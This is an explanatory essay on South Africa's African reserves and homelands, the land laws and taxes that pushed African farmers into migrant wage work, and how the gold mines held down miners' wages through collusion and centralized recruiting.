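# Labor reserves and homelands in southern Africa

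## Reserves, migrant labor and homelands: places, dates and numbers

From the late nineteenth century until 1994, white governments in South Africa kept part of the country as reserves for Africans and drew migrant workers from these reserves. From 1959 on they turned the reserves into ten ethnic territories, the homelands, which critics called Bantustans. Four later received nominal independence, which only South Africa recognized. In 1970 Africans made up about 70 percent of the country's population, and the homelands covered less than 13 percent of its land. Whites elected the central government, which is called Pretoria for short, after the city where it had its offices.

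A composite household, drawn from territory-wide totals and a few recollections, shows roughly how this worked around 1970 in the Transkei, the largest homeland. The wife farms a small plot that her husband got from the chief after paying tax. A 61-year-old man from the Butterworth area, in an interview printed in Baskin (1984), said that a man could have land only after he had paid his wife's tax. The plot yields perhaps two bags of maize to the morgen (a little over two acres), which does not feed the family. The husband is away on contract at a gold mine hundreds of kilometers to the north and sleeps in a compound with other men. His pass ties him to the job, his wife may not join him, and he has to go home when the contract ends. An assembly has met since 1963 in Umtata, the Transkei's capital, and the chief may well sit in it, since chiefs hold 64 of the 109 seats. It has ministers for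 finance, justice, the interior, agriculture and forestry, education, and roads and works (South African History Online), but they have no authority over the mine or the pass.

The family is typical in its dependence on wages, and fairly lucky to have a plot at all. *Development as Unfreedom*, a thesis on mine recruiting in the Transkei, reports that one in four of the territory's inhabitants had no land by the 1940s (Glover, 2015). At a 1969 symposium, whose papers appear in *The Economic Development of the Transkei* (Backer, 1970), the economist D. Hobart Houghton estimated that some 233,000 people from a population of just under two million were probably away at work at any given time. Together they earned about R76 million a year, more than the R68 million that the whole Transkei produced. They probably sent home about a fifth of their earnings, or R65 of the average migrant's R326 a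 year. Hobart Houghton had limited confidence in his figures, but only large errors would change the overall pattern.

A labor reserve is a territory whose main export is workers and whose households live largely on their wages. "Reserve" alone has a narrower legal sense here, meaning land that the law set aside for African occupation, nationally from 1913. Under the migrant labor system, employers hired people from that land on fixed contracts that obliged workers to leave their families behind and return to them afterward. Homelands were the same reserves with governments added. Nominal independence changed their status again but not their dependence on outside wages. *South Africa's Black Homelands* (1983), a declassified CIA intelligence handbook, estimates that more than four-fifths of the homelands' wage earners worked outside them in the early 1980s.

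### Why "dual economy" misleads

Economists of the time explained places like the Transkei with the idea of a dual economy, which W. Arthur Lewis put in its best-known form in the 1950s. In this model, a poor country has a modern sector of mines, factories and commercial farms, which use machinery and reinvest their profits, and a traditional sector of family farms with more workers than the land needs. A family farm loses almost no output when a surplus worker leaves, so the modern sector can keep hiring at a wage only slightly above what the farm provided until the surplus runs out. Profits pay for more machines and jobs. Once the surplus workers are gone, wages rise in both sectors and the division between them disappears. In this model, the poverty of the traditional sector predates the mines and factories, and growth will cure it.

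In his lecture, Hobart Houghton called the Transkei a "stagnant economic backwater", blamed its poverty on inefficient "self-sufficient" farming, and wanted to draw people off the land into more productive work. But he also reported that the Transkei could not feed itself and that its migrants earned more than its whole domestic product. People who bought their maize with mine wages were not self-sufficient, and they had already been part of the modern economy for two or three generations.

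The history doesn't fit the model either. Glover recounts that Transkei farmers adopted new implements and methods with great success in the middle and late nineteenth century, and that the territory sold food to the towns. By the 1930s it imported half its sorghum. In the intervening years, land laws and taxes had restricted what African farmers could do. A 1927 statute also gave the white government the final say over who was a chief. By 1970, legislation had helped create the crowded plots, the authority of the chiefs who allotted them and the absence of husbands, so "traditional" is a poor description of any of them.

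Chiefs had allotted land long before any white parliament became involved. *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025) describes the office of chief as keeping an uneven but surprisingly durable air of precolonial authenticity. The South African government tried to make use of this authenticity.

Some writers go further and reverse the dual-economy argument. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson wrote in *Why Nations Fail* that the "Homelands were what enabled the development of the white economy" (quoted in the study guide LitCharts). This claim is stronger than the point about law, and more disputable. Evans notes that from the interwar years the gold mines relied more heavily on men from Mozambique, Malawi and elsewhere in tropical Africa, partly to avoid competition for workers at home. Recent historians also attribute the land law of 1913 more to white farmers than to mine owners. White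 employers plainly gained from the reserves, but it is harder to say whether the white economy could have grown without them.

### From reserves to nominal independence

The legal sequence took eight decades, counting from the first national land law to the end.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1913 | The Natives Land Act fixes the reserves at about 7 percent of the country and restricts African land purchase elsewhere. |
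| 1927 | The Native Administration Act confirms the government's power to appoint and dismiss chiefs. |
| 1936 | The Native Trust and Land Act promises to enlarge the reserves to about 13 percent. A companion act abolishes the vote that some Africans still had in the Cape. |
| 1948 | The National Party wins power under the slogan "apartheid", Afrikaans for separateness. |
| 1951 | The Bantu Authorities Act makes chiefs the basis of government in the reserves. |
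| 1959 | The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act recognizes eight African "national units", later ten. |
| 1963 | The Transkei becomes the first self-governing homeland. |
| 1970 | The Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act provides for Africans to be citizens of a homeland, including those who live elsewhere. |
| 1976–81 | Pretoria declares Transkei (1976), Bophuthatswana (1977), Venda (1979) and Ciskei (1981) independent. |
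| 1994 | South Africa takes all ten homelands back in as white rule ends. |

These steps did not follow a plan, at least until late in the process. The National Party had no scheme for independent homelands when it took office in 1948, according to Evans. In 1951 Hendrik Verwoerd, then minister of native affairs and later the prime minister most closely associated with the policy, neither foresaw ethnic self-government nor wanted it. As late as 1968, the responsible minister set conditions for independence that would have taken a homeland at least a generation to meet, according to *The Black Homelands of South Africa* (Butler, Rotberg and Adams, 1978). The Transkei became nominally independent in 1976, the year that study was finished.

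The homelands' constitutional status changed much more than their territory. At the end of 1974 the South African government still had to acquire a fifth of the land promised in the 1936 act, and it refused to consider going beyond that quota.

### The ten homelands

The reserves were the land that the wars, treaties and confiscations of the nineteenth century had left in African hands, and many of the pieces were small and far apart. Butler and colleagues counted 29 major and 41 minor pieces in KwaZulu, spread across the province of Natal. Bophuthatswana had 19 at the time. One of them reached within thirteen miles of Pretoria, and another, Thaba 'Nchu, was in the middle of the Orange Free State. By 1982 the South African government had reduced Bophuthatswana to seven pieces, but KwaZulu still had more than sixty. The Transkei, about the size of Switzerland, was far more compact, with one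 large block and two small ones.

The rules for consolidating the fragments kept the most useful land out of the homelands. The total area had to stay within the 1936 quota, and the number of pieces was to be reduced as far as possible. White South Africa was also to keep the corridors for its railways, roads and power lines, along with every existing or planned port. KwaZulu lay beside a long stretch of the Indian Ocean coast and regarded Richards Bay as its natural harbor. White South Africa kept the harbor, and KwaZulu's leaders considered their country virtually landlocked.

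The homeland map followed ethnicity inconsistently, although ethnicity was its stated principle. The Xhosa got two homelands, separated by a strip of white farms, while the Pedi and the North Ndebele shared one. About 318,000 Africans belonged to groups for which the government planned no homeland at all. Butler and colleagues argue that neither KwaZulu nor Bophuthatswana was a homeland in any meaningful historical sense. Zulu and Tswana people had lived in these areas since the nineteenth century, but the areas were remnants of much larger territories, and at the start of the twentieth century as many Zulu and Tswana lived outside them as inside.

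The table below lists areas and 1980 populations from the CIA handbook, along with shares that Butler and colleagues took from the 1970 census. "Assigned" means everyone the South African government counted as belonging to a homeland, mainly by language, wherever they lived.

| Homeland | Main people assigned | Area (sq. km) | Assigned, 1980 | Resident, 1980 | Share of that people living in their own homeland, 1970 |
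|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | Xhosa | 41,620 | 4,298,000 | 2,622,000 | 55% (with Ciskei) |
| Bophuthatswana | Tswana | 38,000 | 2,435,000 | 1,329,000 | 35% |
| KwaZulu | Zulu | 31,000 | 5,421,000 | 3,178,000 | 51% |
| Lebowa | Pedi, North Ndebele | 22,476 | 2,501,000 | 1,658,000 | 53% |
| Gazankulu | Shangaan, Tsonga | 6,750 | 889,000 | 477,000 | 32% |
| Venda | Venda | 6,500 | 521,000 | 453,000 | 67% |
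| Ciskei | Xhosa | 5,530 | 1,354,000 | 630,000 | 55% (with Transkei) |
| KaNgwane | Swazi | 3,720 | 716,000 | 160,000 | 16% |
| KwaNdebele | South Ndebele | 750 | 380,000 | 166,000 | no figure |
| Qwaqwa | Southern Sotho | 482 | 1,793,000 | 155,000 | 1.6% |
| All ten | | 156,828 | 20,308,000 | 10,828,000 | 42% of all Africans |

In 1970, a little over 40 percent of Africans in South Africa lived in their own group's homeland. Another 4 percent lived in another group's homeland, and the remaining 54 percent lived in what the law called white areas. Qwaqwa was the extreme case. Only about 24,000 of South Africa's 1.45 million Southern Sotho lived in this small mountain area, their designated homeland. The Venda were the only group with more than 60 percent of its people living in their designated homeland.

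The South African government did not think these figures refuted separate development, its official name for the policy, which rested partly on the view that long residence in a place gave an African no rights there. Under the policy, a Sotho family could live in Johannesburg for three generations and still belong to Qwaqwa. Butler and colleagues calculated how many people would have to move for settlement to match the policy. Sorting Africans among the existing homelands by group would require moving about 600,000 people, while separating black from white across the whole country would require moving nearly nine million.

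In 1980 the homelands had 10.8 million residents, 53 percent of the 20.3 million people assigned to them. These figures overstate how much the gap had narrowed since 1970, because the resident counts include people of other groups. The CIA estimated that only about two-thirds of Bophuthatswana's residents were Tswana. That makes roughly 890,000 Tswana living there out of 2.4 million assigned, or 36 percent, about the same share as in 1970. Elsewhere the growth was real, and the South African government caused much of it. Qwaqwa grew from about 25,000 people to 155,000 in ten years as officials removed Africans from white areas. Its new schools drew an estimated 70,000 students, most of them from families who stayed in those areas. Qwaqwa's residents still came to less than a tenth of the number assigned to it.

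None of these counts is exact. The CIA warned that South African population surveys were only moderately reliable, and that the government stopped collecting data on a homeland once it became nominally independent. KwaNdebele officials claimed 500,000 inhabitants, three times the official number. The handbook's text, which uses a later total than its table, gives 12 million homeland residents and another 10 million people assigned to homelands but living elsewhere. By any of these figures, millions of people were officially assigned to homelands where they did not live. Homeland residents were mostly women, children and old people.

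### Offices and flags without power

The South African government chose to preserve the reserves and build them up as states. It could have let Africans buy land and settle where they liked, or gone on governing the reserves as poor rural districts under white magistrates, as it had governed the Transkei for decades. Early in the century, a few African leaders, among them the newspaper editor J. T. Jabavu, had seen merit in reservation because it kept some land out of white hands. South African History Online's *Transkei Constitution Act No 48 commences* records that the 1963 constitution provided for a Transkeian citizenship and flag. When KwaNdebele's assembly voted in 1982 to seek independence, the territory first had to acquire a capital, office buildings and paved roads. Meanwhile, employers and the South African government still decided migrants' wages and where they and their families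 could live.

Marxist scholars of the 1970s, chiefly Harold Wolpe and Martin Legassick, argued that the South African government set up homeland institutions it did not mean to obey because these puppet regimes kept labor cheap and docile. This accounts for the poverty of the reserves and for the labor contracts. It does less to explain why the homelands were given flags, since mines had recruited for decades from reserves that had none. Evans puts more weight on politics, arguing that as African colonies won independence and African nationalists at home demanded the vote, Pretoria offered self-government in ethnic enclaves as a substitute. The two explanations are compatible, but the second better explains why the forms of statehood appeared when they did. Steve Biko, the Black Consciousness leader, called the result the "greatest single fraud ever invented by white politicians". Butler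 and colleagues, writing before the outcome was known, thought that even limited concessions might open opportunities that Pretoria had not intended. Pretoria also had some reason to hope for acceptance abroad, since for many years leaders in Britain and the United States declined to rule out recognizing the homelands.

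## How land law and taxes made African farmers depend on wages

In 1970 a typical Transkei household bought much of its food with mine wages, but a century earlier many families there and in the neighboring Ciskei lived by selling food. The historian Colin Bundy reconstructed this trade in *The Response of African Peasants in the Cape to Economic Changes, 1870-1910*, largely from magistrates' reports and testimony to government commissions. In 1873 Africans in Herschel, a district bordering Basutoland (now Lesotho), sold 6,000 bags of wheat, 30,000 bags of corn and 1,000 bales of wool. In Peddie, near the coast, about thirty African landowners had farms of 500 to 1,000 acres by 1865. A compiler of statistics judged in 1870 that Peddie produced more than the white district of Albany.

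Most of these sellers farmed communal land and sold what their families did not need. A much smaller group bought land, fenced it and hired workers. One of them, S. Sonjica, later described his start in a speech. He went out to work for wages around the time of the 1877 war, sent part of his pay to his father as custom required, and secretly banked the rest until he had £80. With this he bought a team of oxen and a plow, which meant he could stop working for wages and farm instead, and a few years later he bought a small farm.

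Other Africans farmed land that whites owned. Some paid a cash rent, and others farmed "on the halves", giving the owner a share of the crop. Bundy cites testimony that these sharecroppers sometimes cultivated the land better than white farmers did.

### How the choices narrowed

In 1875 African peasants sold £19,273 worth of produce in the town of Alice, in the Ciskei, and spent £21,073 in its shops, about a fifth of it on food. In 1925 they sold only £10,376 worth and spent almost as much as before, but nearly two-thirds of the money went on food. Prices changed over those fifty years, so the totals are hard to compare, but the shift towards buying food is clear enough. Wages from elsewhere presumably covered much of the gap between sales and spending.

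Bundy considers the loss of land the most important cause. After the war of 1877–78, the Cape government confiscated the Gaika people's land in the Ciskei, and reports from the area began to describe overcrowding, debt and young men without plots. The conquest of the last independent chiefdoms followed in the 1890s (Beinart and Dubow, *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa*, 1995). While the frontier was still dangerous, Cape officials had encouraged prosperous African farmers as allies against the chiefs. Bundy argues that officials had less use for these allies as conquest advanced, while mine owners and white farmers wanted more workers. Richard Rose-Innes, a witness before a government commission of 1903–05, proposed giving each man a plot to cultivate where his family could stay when he went away to work, but not one large enough to make him a farmer. This was one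 witness's proposal, but it closely resembles the later migrant labor system.

Taxes meant that every household needed cash. A hut tax charged a household for each dwelling, and a poll tax charged each adult man regardless of his income. From 1925 a uniform South African law required every African man of working age to pay £1 a year, plus ten shillings for each hut in a reserve. The amount stayed the same after a bad harvest, when a family had least to sell.

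Cash taxes pushed African farmers into wage work where they had too little land to grow a surplus or no good way to sell one. Farmers who could sell their produce could pay the tax with that income. *Women, agriculture and social change in Southern Rhodesia, 1898-1934* found that people in the Goromonzi district, in what is now Zimbabwe, sold food and beer and paid their taxes without working for wages. They lived near the capital and several mines.

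African farmers in the Cape found it harder to sell their crops. Railways mostly bypassed the reserves, and ox wagons could not compete with trains. On the diamond fields, American wheat that came by rail from Cape Town undercut wheat from Basutoland, which had been the chief supplier. By 1900 freight costs made Transkei crops difficult to sell at all. The local trader was often the only buyer, and one official report described traders who bought grain at £1 a measure and sold it at £3. Customs rules favored white farmers, since their implements came in duty-free while hoes for African use carried a 25 percent duty. The Cape official W. E. Stanford contrasted easy access to the labor market with "the difficulty or absolute lack of transport for agricultural produce".

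The shift to wage labor came late and quickly in Pondoland, in the eastern Transkei. Its people lived largely outside the cash economy until the Cape annexed it in 1894. The government then imposed taxes, traders moved in, and families sold surplus grain, while men began leaving to work in Johannesburg. According to an official report of 1893, the African territories seemed to supply labor "in proportion to the length of time their inhabitants have enjoyed good government".

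### When did peasant farming collapse?

Bundy argued against an older view, summarized in Chachage's *Historicizing the African Peasantry with Colin Bundy*, that the tribal economy was inherently weak and that Africans could not adapt to the market. The sales figures are evidence against that view. Bundy accepts some of the causes that older historians stressed, including drought, cattle disease, the division of plots among heirs and the keeping of cattle for reasons other than profit, but he argues that these did the most damage where land was already short.

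Critics have challenged Bundy's dates more successfully. *The rise and fall of the South African peasantry* treats 1890 to 1913 as the crucial years in the Cape, but Moll (1988), in *No Blade of Grass*, places the Transkei's farming crisis in the early 1930s, when depression and drought coincided. The territory's cattle herd grew by 8.8 percent a year in the 1920s and then shrank slightly over the next twenty years. For the South African reserves as a whole, Mosley, in *The Settler Economies*, cites an estimate that most of the fall in output per head came after 1955.

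Lacey's fieldwork in two Ciskei districts, reported in *The Origins of a Coercive Labour System in South Africa 1890-1933* (1982), suggests how both sides can be partly right. Families who owned their land outright avoided depending on wages until the drought of the 1930s. They sent sons out to work but used the money to buy cattle and implements, and spent more and more of it on food only after 1930. On the small surveyed plots that Africans held from the state for an annual rent, few families could live from farming alone after 1913. Moll likewise reports that Transkei households bought much of their livestock with migrants' wages. Many families needed wages to keep farming long before their farming failed, so a growing herd in the 1920s is poor evidence that its owners could do without the mines.

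### What the three acts forbade and allowed

Three laws entrenched the limits on African farmers' choices. The first initially applied only to the Cape district of Glen Grey, and later to parts of the Transkei. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who was then prime minister of the Cape, got it through parliament.

| Act | Forbade | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Glen Grey Act, 1894 | Holding more than one plot, or a plot larger than four morgen (about eight and a half acres) | Individual title to a surveyed plot |
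| Natives Land Act, 1913 | African purchase or cash rental of land outside the reserves without official consent; sharecropping on white-owned land; white purchase inside the reserves | Living on a white-owned farm in exchange for labor; African land purchase in the Cape, where the right to vote depended on property |
| Native Trust and Land Act, 1936 | African purchase outside the reserves and the areas chosen to enlarge them, now in the Cape too | State purchase of land for the reserves, up to about 13 percent of the country; labor tenancy, under closer regulation |

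The Glen Grey limit was far below the 40 to 80 acres that the Cape had given each Mfengu farmer in the 1850s and 1860s. The Mfengu had been its allies in the frontier wars. Under the rule of one man, one plot, a successful farmer could not buy out his neighbor, so nobody could repeat Sonjica's career inside the district. The act also imposed a tax of ten shillings on men who did not go out to work for part of the year. Officials hardly managed to collect the tax, and the Cape repealed it in 1905, but the limit on plot size lasted much longer.

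The 1913 act covered the whole country but changed less at first than its terms suggest. In the Orange Free State, white landowners began evicting tenants in anticipation of it. The writer Sol Plaatje, who traveled among these families, wrote that the African had become "not actually a slave, but a pariah in the land of his birth". Evans recounts that enforcement was uneven elsewhere, and that both sharecropping and African land purchases went on for years. Many white landowners didn't live on their land or lacked the money to farm it, and some African sharecroppers on such land still made a profit in the mid-twentieth century.

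Even so, the act preserved labor tenancy, though it was meant to eliminate cash renting and sharecropping. Cash tenants and sharecroppers worked for themselves, and a good harvest made them richer. Labor tenants worked for the landowner for part of the year in return for a place to live, plow and graze livestock.

The 1936 act gave newly bought land to a state body, the South African Native Trust, so the reserves could grow without any increase in the number of African landowners. Officials governed Africans living on this land by proclamation, which let them make rules without going back to parliament.

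### Who wanted the land acts

Marxist historians in the 1970s argued that mine owners pressed for the 1913 act to secure cheap migrant workers. This fitted Harold Wolpe's theory that farming in the reserves subsidized low wages. The mines certainly benefited from the reserves, but later research gives little support to the idea that mine owners designed them. According to Evans, Harvey Feinberg found that Free State farmers influenced the act and found no evidence of a mining lobby behind it. Evans also mentions the influence of imperial humanitarians. William Beinart and Peter Delius call the act "a holding operation and a statement of intent about segregation on the land".

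Mine owners may have influenced the act without lobbying for it publicly, as powerful industries sometimes do. But they had reasons to dislike parts of it. Lacey points out that most owners of the big land companies also had interests in mines. One mining group controlled some 2.4 million acres through its land company, which made it the largest landowner in the country. Such companies profited from African tenants and resisted attempts to outlaw "squatting", the official word for independent tenancy.

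White farmers were also ambivalent about reserves. They wanted to stop Africans from competing with them and to turn tenants into farmworkers, but a reserve gave Africans somewhere to go if they refused farm work. The National Party, which depended on rural voters, took office in 1924 and dropped the existing plan to add land to the reserves. Lacey argues that this decision alarmed mining companies. They needed workers whose families could partly support themselves at home, but families were leaving the overcrowded reserves for the towns.

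In a parliamentary committee between 1930 and 1932, the parties agreed that the mines would get larger reserves and farmers would keep their labor tenants. The 1936 legislation largely carried out this compromise. The case that mine owners helped shape the law is therefore stronger for the 1936 act than for the 1913 act, when farmers' demands counted for more. Neither group chose the locations of the reserves, which conquest had largely determined.

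Some Africans also accepted reserves. J. T. Jabavu disliked much of the 1913 act but thought reserves would prevent further loss of land, and he trusted J. W. Sauer, the white liberal who guided the act through parliament. Other African leaders ostracized him for this. Clements Kadalie led the Industrial and Commercial Workers' Union, a mass movement of the 1920s. He opposed the bills that became the 1936 laws but accepted segregation as "natural". Others hoped that a separate area would at least attract state money for development.

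Jabavu's argument was reasonable, given how much land Africans had already lost. A ban on white purchases protects the land reserved for Africans. But that ban came with another on Africans buying land elsewhere, which they had been doing. Bundy records that between 1902 and 1907 they bought 20,000 acres in the Cape district of Komgha, largely from struggling white farmers.

### Betterment: fences, culling and new villages

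By the 1930s the land in the reserves was wearing out. Transkei families plowed steep slopes and riverbanks because they had no better land, and they stopped leaving fields fallow. White magistrates mostly blamed the erosion on overstocking and custom. The African members of the Transkei's council agreed that the erosion was serious but blamed landlessness and poverty. They opposed taxes on livestock and warned that people would resist forced limits on their herds. White farmers also had erosion problems, but Moll notes that they had ample land, cheap labor and massive state aid to help them recover.

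The government responded with "betterment", a program to reorganize farming in the reserves. Under a 1939 proclamation, the minister consulted the residents of an area and declared it a betterment area. Officials then decided how many cattle it could carry, counted the animals and marked the excess, which the owners had to slaughter or remove. Anyone who kept livestock from the count or refused to cull could lose the animals, pay a £20 fine or go to prison for three months. Finally, fences separated fields from pasture and divided the pasture into paddocks, so that grass could recover in one while cattle grazed in another.

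Officials completed a first scheme in a ward of the Butterworth district within a few months, for £2,600. Extending the fences to the whole Transkei would have cost up to £2.7 million, and during the war the department was short of staff and fencing. Some communities also used the consultation clause in court, claiming that nobody had consulted them. By 1945 the Transkei had 114 betterment areas among its 800 or so local units, but culling was complete in only three wards.

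A larger plan followed in 1944–45, which the government described as rehabilitation of the reserves. Planners would move scattered homesteads into villages to free land for grazing, and take badly eroded fields out of use. Some families would farm, with rights to fields and pasture. The rest would give up farming altogether and live in the villages without land or livestock, dependent on wages. Planned spending on soil conservation and reclamation rose from £90,000 in 1945 to almost £1.4 million in 1953. After 1954 the state forcibly reorganized land on a large scale, which helped provoke rural revolts.

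Moll sees a political purpose in measures such as fencing and culling, since officials feared that failing farms would drive Africans to the cities, where they could organize. The erosion was also real, and in Moll's account it had clearly reduced harvests in the Transkei. But these measures could do little about the main problem, too many people and animals on too little land.

### Southern Rhodesia

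The British South Africa Company, a chartered company, occupied Southern Rhodesia in 1890. Machingaidze explains in *Company rule and agricultural development* that it treated the land as its own commercial asset, to sell to settlers on easy terms. But at first most Africans stayed where they were and went on farming.

The economist W. J. Barber explained the colony's labor supply with W. Arthur Lewis's model, in which farms have workers to spare. Barber assumed that half of all adult men could leave for a year without any loss of farm output. Arrighi (1970), in *Labour Supplies in Historical Perspective*, replied that men helped to plant and harvest, made tools and cloth, and settled disputes. If so many men had been idle, employers should have found workers easily from the start. Instead, employers complained of severe shortages between 1896 and 1903, from 1905 to 1911, and again from 1916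 to 1919.

Arrighi argued that Africans were reluctant to work in the mines because selling produce was a better way to earn money. They supplied most of the mines' food before 1904, and an estimate for 1903 put their yearly income from grain, other produce and livestock at about £350,000. Another estimate from that year suggested that earning cash through wage work generally took about three times the effort of earning it by selling produce. These are estimates made at the time rather than measurements, but they suggest that avoiding mine work made economic sense.

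According to Arrighi, real wages were lower in 1922 than in 1904, even after fifteen years in which workers were usually scarce. In an ordinary market, such a long shortage would have raised pay. Mine owners had begun to organize hiring together after a financial crisis in 1903, and they looked to the state to supply more workers at the wage they wanted to pay.

*Development under the surface* (Andersson and Green, 2013) describes the first Rhodesian reserves as a half-hearted attempt to guarantee Africans some land. In 1909 the administration introduced a rent for Africans living on white-owned land, partly to curb their competition and partly to obtain farmworkers. In the 1920s white landowners raised rents and added charges for grazing and for dipping cattle against disease. More families moved to the reserves, and the chief native commissioner's report for 1926 was the first to describe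 them as having too many people.

Marketing rules in the 1930s further reduced African farmers' returns. By Mosley's figures, an African grower around 1940 probably received five or six shillings for a bag of maize. The state board paid about ten and a half shillings a bag at the railway for maize sold within the colony, and nearly seven for maize it exported. The cost of bags and transport explains some of the difference, but the system also kept part of the price from African growers.

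Mosley is one of Arrighi's main critics. Arrighi wrote that peasant productivity declined progressively, but Mosley's series does not show this. African grain output per head was 2.9 bags in 1914, 3.6 in 1921, 2.4 in 1940 and 3.0 in 1955. African-owned cattle increased from 55,000 in 1902, soon after war and cattle plague, to 1.6 million in 1931. Mosley warns that the data are weak. They also measure what people produced, while Arrighi was asking how people got cash. A family could harvest as much grain per head as its parents had and still need a wage to pay the tax. So the series weakens Arrighi's claim of progressive decline much more than his argument that politics created the labor supply. Clarke (1976) thought Arrighi had largely proved that argument, though he wanted a fuller critique of Lewis's model.

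Land policy may also have discouraged African farmers from raising their yields. Mosley found that in 1938 the more crowded reserves generally had higher yields per acre, as one would expect if people farmed more intensively when land ran short. But six crowded districts had low yields, and in five of them whites had received more than two-thirds of the land. Mosley suggests that farmers there ignored official advice because they expected to lose their fields if they succeeded. One African council member told a commission in 1944 that if people followed the government's farming instructors, "there is a danger that some of our land will be taken away".

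Some Africans prospered under segregation. The government set aside Native Purchase Areas where Africans could buy farms, and those who could afford one left the crowded reserves. Andersson and Green report that by the 1960s these farmers produced about a third of everything that Africans sold. The authorities had not expected this, and they tried and failed to regain control in the 1950s.

Most people in the reserves had no such way out, but the pressure on land did not always produce enough workers. *Settler Farmers and Coerced African Labour in Southern Rhodesia, 1936–46* (1992) shows that poorer white farmers could not find enough workers at the wages they offered, because Africans could get better jobs elsewhere in the colony or in South Africa. Arrighi, by contrast, held that labor became plentiful after the early decades. In 1942 the government passed the Compulsory Native Labour Act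 and conscripted thousands of men to work for these farmers. Some men left for South Africa to avoid it.

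## How migrant workers' wages were kept low

South Africa's gold mines, the largest employers of migrant labor in the region, complained of labor shortages much as employers in Southern Rhodesia did. Yet the economist Francis Wilson, who reconstructed the industry's wages from 1911 to 1969, found that black miners' real wages were probably lower in 1969 than in 1911. Meanwhile, Nattrass and Seekings (2010), in *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa*, estimate that the country's economy grew about tenfold between the early 1930s and the early 1970s.

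Mine owners kept wages low partly by agreeing with one another what to pay. Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that farming in the reserves also let employers pay a man less than it cost to keep his family. Both explanations can be true. If collusion held wages down, mines that set their own pay should have offered more, whereas Wolpe's argument implies that employers should have faced pressure to raise pay as farming in the reserves declined.

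### Hiring without competition

Gold mines could compete for workers but had little reason to compete for customers, because governments fixed the gold price and a mine could sell everything it produced at that price. Six large finance houses dominated the industry, and their association, the Chamber of Mines, founded in 1889, soon tried to stop them from bidding against each other for labor. According to its annual report for 1892, the companies had "entered into an Agreement not to pay above a certain maximum". In *The Management of African Workers' Wages at South African Mines*, Maqutu (2022) traces this policy through official records. British officials accepted the policy when they took over the Transvaal, where the gold was. In a Colonial Office communication of 1901, they said that mine owners were entitled to combine to push wages down and that the government should enforce the resulting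 contracts.

Agreements to hold down wages tend to break down, because a mine that secretly pays more attracts more workers. The Chamber of Mines made cheating less useful by centralizing recruitment. In 1901 it set up the Witwatersrand Native Labour Association, which hired workers and supplied them to the mines. From 1912 a sister body, the Native Recruiting Corporation, hired in South Africa and the neighboring British territories, while the older association concentrated on Mozambique and the tropics.

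In the reserves, the recruiter was often the local trader, who already sold food to families on credit. He offered men part of their wages in advance, and once a family had spent the advance, it needed the man to leave for work. Pinnock (1980), in *Some reflections on the work of a private labour recruiter*, calls these advances "the bribe that became a necessity".

The Chamber's later wage ceiling, the "maximum average", applied to the average pay on a mine. Many underground workers were on piece rates, and a fixed maximum for each man would have removed the incentive to work faster. Under the averaging rule, a mine could pay a fast driller well only if it paid other men less. With a ceiling of 25, for example, a mine that paid half its men 30 could pay the other half no more than 20 on average. This allowed managers to reward effort without drawing workers away from other mines.

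Contracts and compounds limited what the men could do about their pay. A recruit signed on for a fixed period, and leaving early was a crime under the Native Labour Regulation Act of 1911 and the older master-and-servant laws. He lived in a compound, a closed men-only barracks run by a manager with his own African police. He could hardly look for a better job from there, and organizing was risky. Lucas (1985), in *Mines and Migrants in South Africa*, dates the right to quit to the mid-1970s, when American unions boycotted South African coal, saying that indentured workers had mined it.

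Miners could also receive less than the contract rate. In 1913 more than a thousand men in four compounds refused to work without a raise. The government sent in troops, then appointed a magistrate to investigate the miners' complaints. He reported in 1914 that the men who drilled holes for blasting were paid by the inch, but first had to shovel away the rock from the last blast, without pay and sometimes for hours. A man who then failed to drill the minimum depth earned nothing for the shift, and he might have to work longer to complete his contract. The Native Recruiting Corporation had deliberately left the shoveling out of the written contract, explaining in a November 1913 circular that mentioning it might "needlessly alarm" recruits.

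### What a single buyer can do

Economists call a market with one buyer, or several acting as one, a monopsony. A made-up example shows why mine owners would want one. Suppose a few men will work for 20 a month, and the wage has to rise by 0.1 to attract each additional thousand. With L thousand workers, the wage is w = 20 + 0.1L. Each worker adds 60 a month to the mines' income after all costs except wages.

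If the mines compete, a mine that pays less than 60 will lose its men to a neighbor that offers slightly more, so the wage rises to 60. Then 20 + 0.1L = 60, so L = 400, and the mines employ 400,000 men.

A single buyer stops hiring well before that, because to attract more men it has to raise the wage for everyone it already employs. Its total wage bill is wL, or 20L + 0.1L², so each additional worker costs it 20 + 0.2L. It hires until this cost equals the 60 that a worker brings in, at L = 200 and a wage of 40. Hiring another thousand men would then cost about 40 each in wages, plus another 20 per new man to cover the raise of 0.1 for the 200,000 men already at work.

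An employer in this position will always complain of a shortage. It would hire more men at a wage of 40, since each brings in 60, but no more will come at that wage. Knight (1977), in *Labour Supply in the South African Economy*, similarly argues that white farmers' traditional complaints showed only that they wanted more workers at the wages they were paying.

The buyer can look for more people who will accept the current wage instead of raising it. Suppose its recruiters open up new territory and double the number of men available at every wage, so that w = 20 + 0.05L. An additional worker now costs 20 + 0.1L, which reaches 60 at L = 400, where the wage is still 40.

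| Situation | Workers hired | Monthly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Mines compete for the original labor pool | 400,000 | 60 |
| Mines act as one buyer in the original pool | 200,000 | 40 |
| Mines act as one buyer in a doubled pool | 400,000 | 40 |

With twice as large a pool of workers to draw on, the mines could hire as many as they would have under competition while paying them a third less. Recruiting abroad gave them roughly that larger pool. Between 1910 and 1940, up to half of African mineworkers came from outside South Africa, and by the early 1970s 62 percent did. In 1973, 39 percent of the foreign workers came from Malawi and 27 percent from Mozambique. Foreign workers' contracts ran from six months to two years.

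The diamond mines allow a rough check on the importance of collusion. They belonged to the Chamber but set their wages independently. From 1964 they raised pay well above that in the rest of the industry, even though the real price of diamonds was falling. Lucas also attributes the higher pay to the greater risk of theft at diamond mines, which made a stable workforce more valuable, and to Harry Oppenheimer, who ran De Beers and personally favored higher pay. The comparison still suggests that gold mines kept wages lower than they had to.

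In 1970, nonwhite workers in manufacturing earned on average three times as much as those in gold mining. Most men from the reserves could not simply move to factory jobs, because the pass laws restricted who could work in town. The Chamber of Mines' power as a buyer of labor depended partly on these laws.

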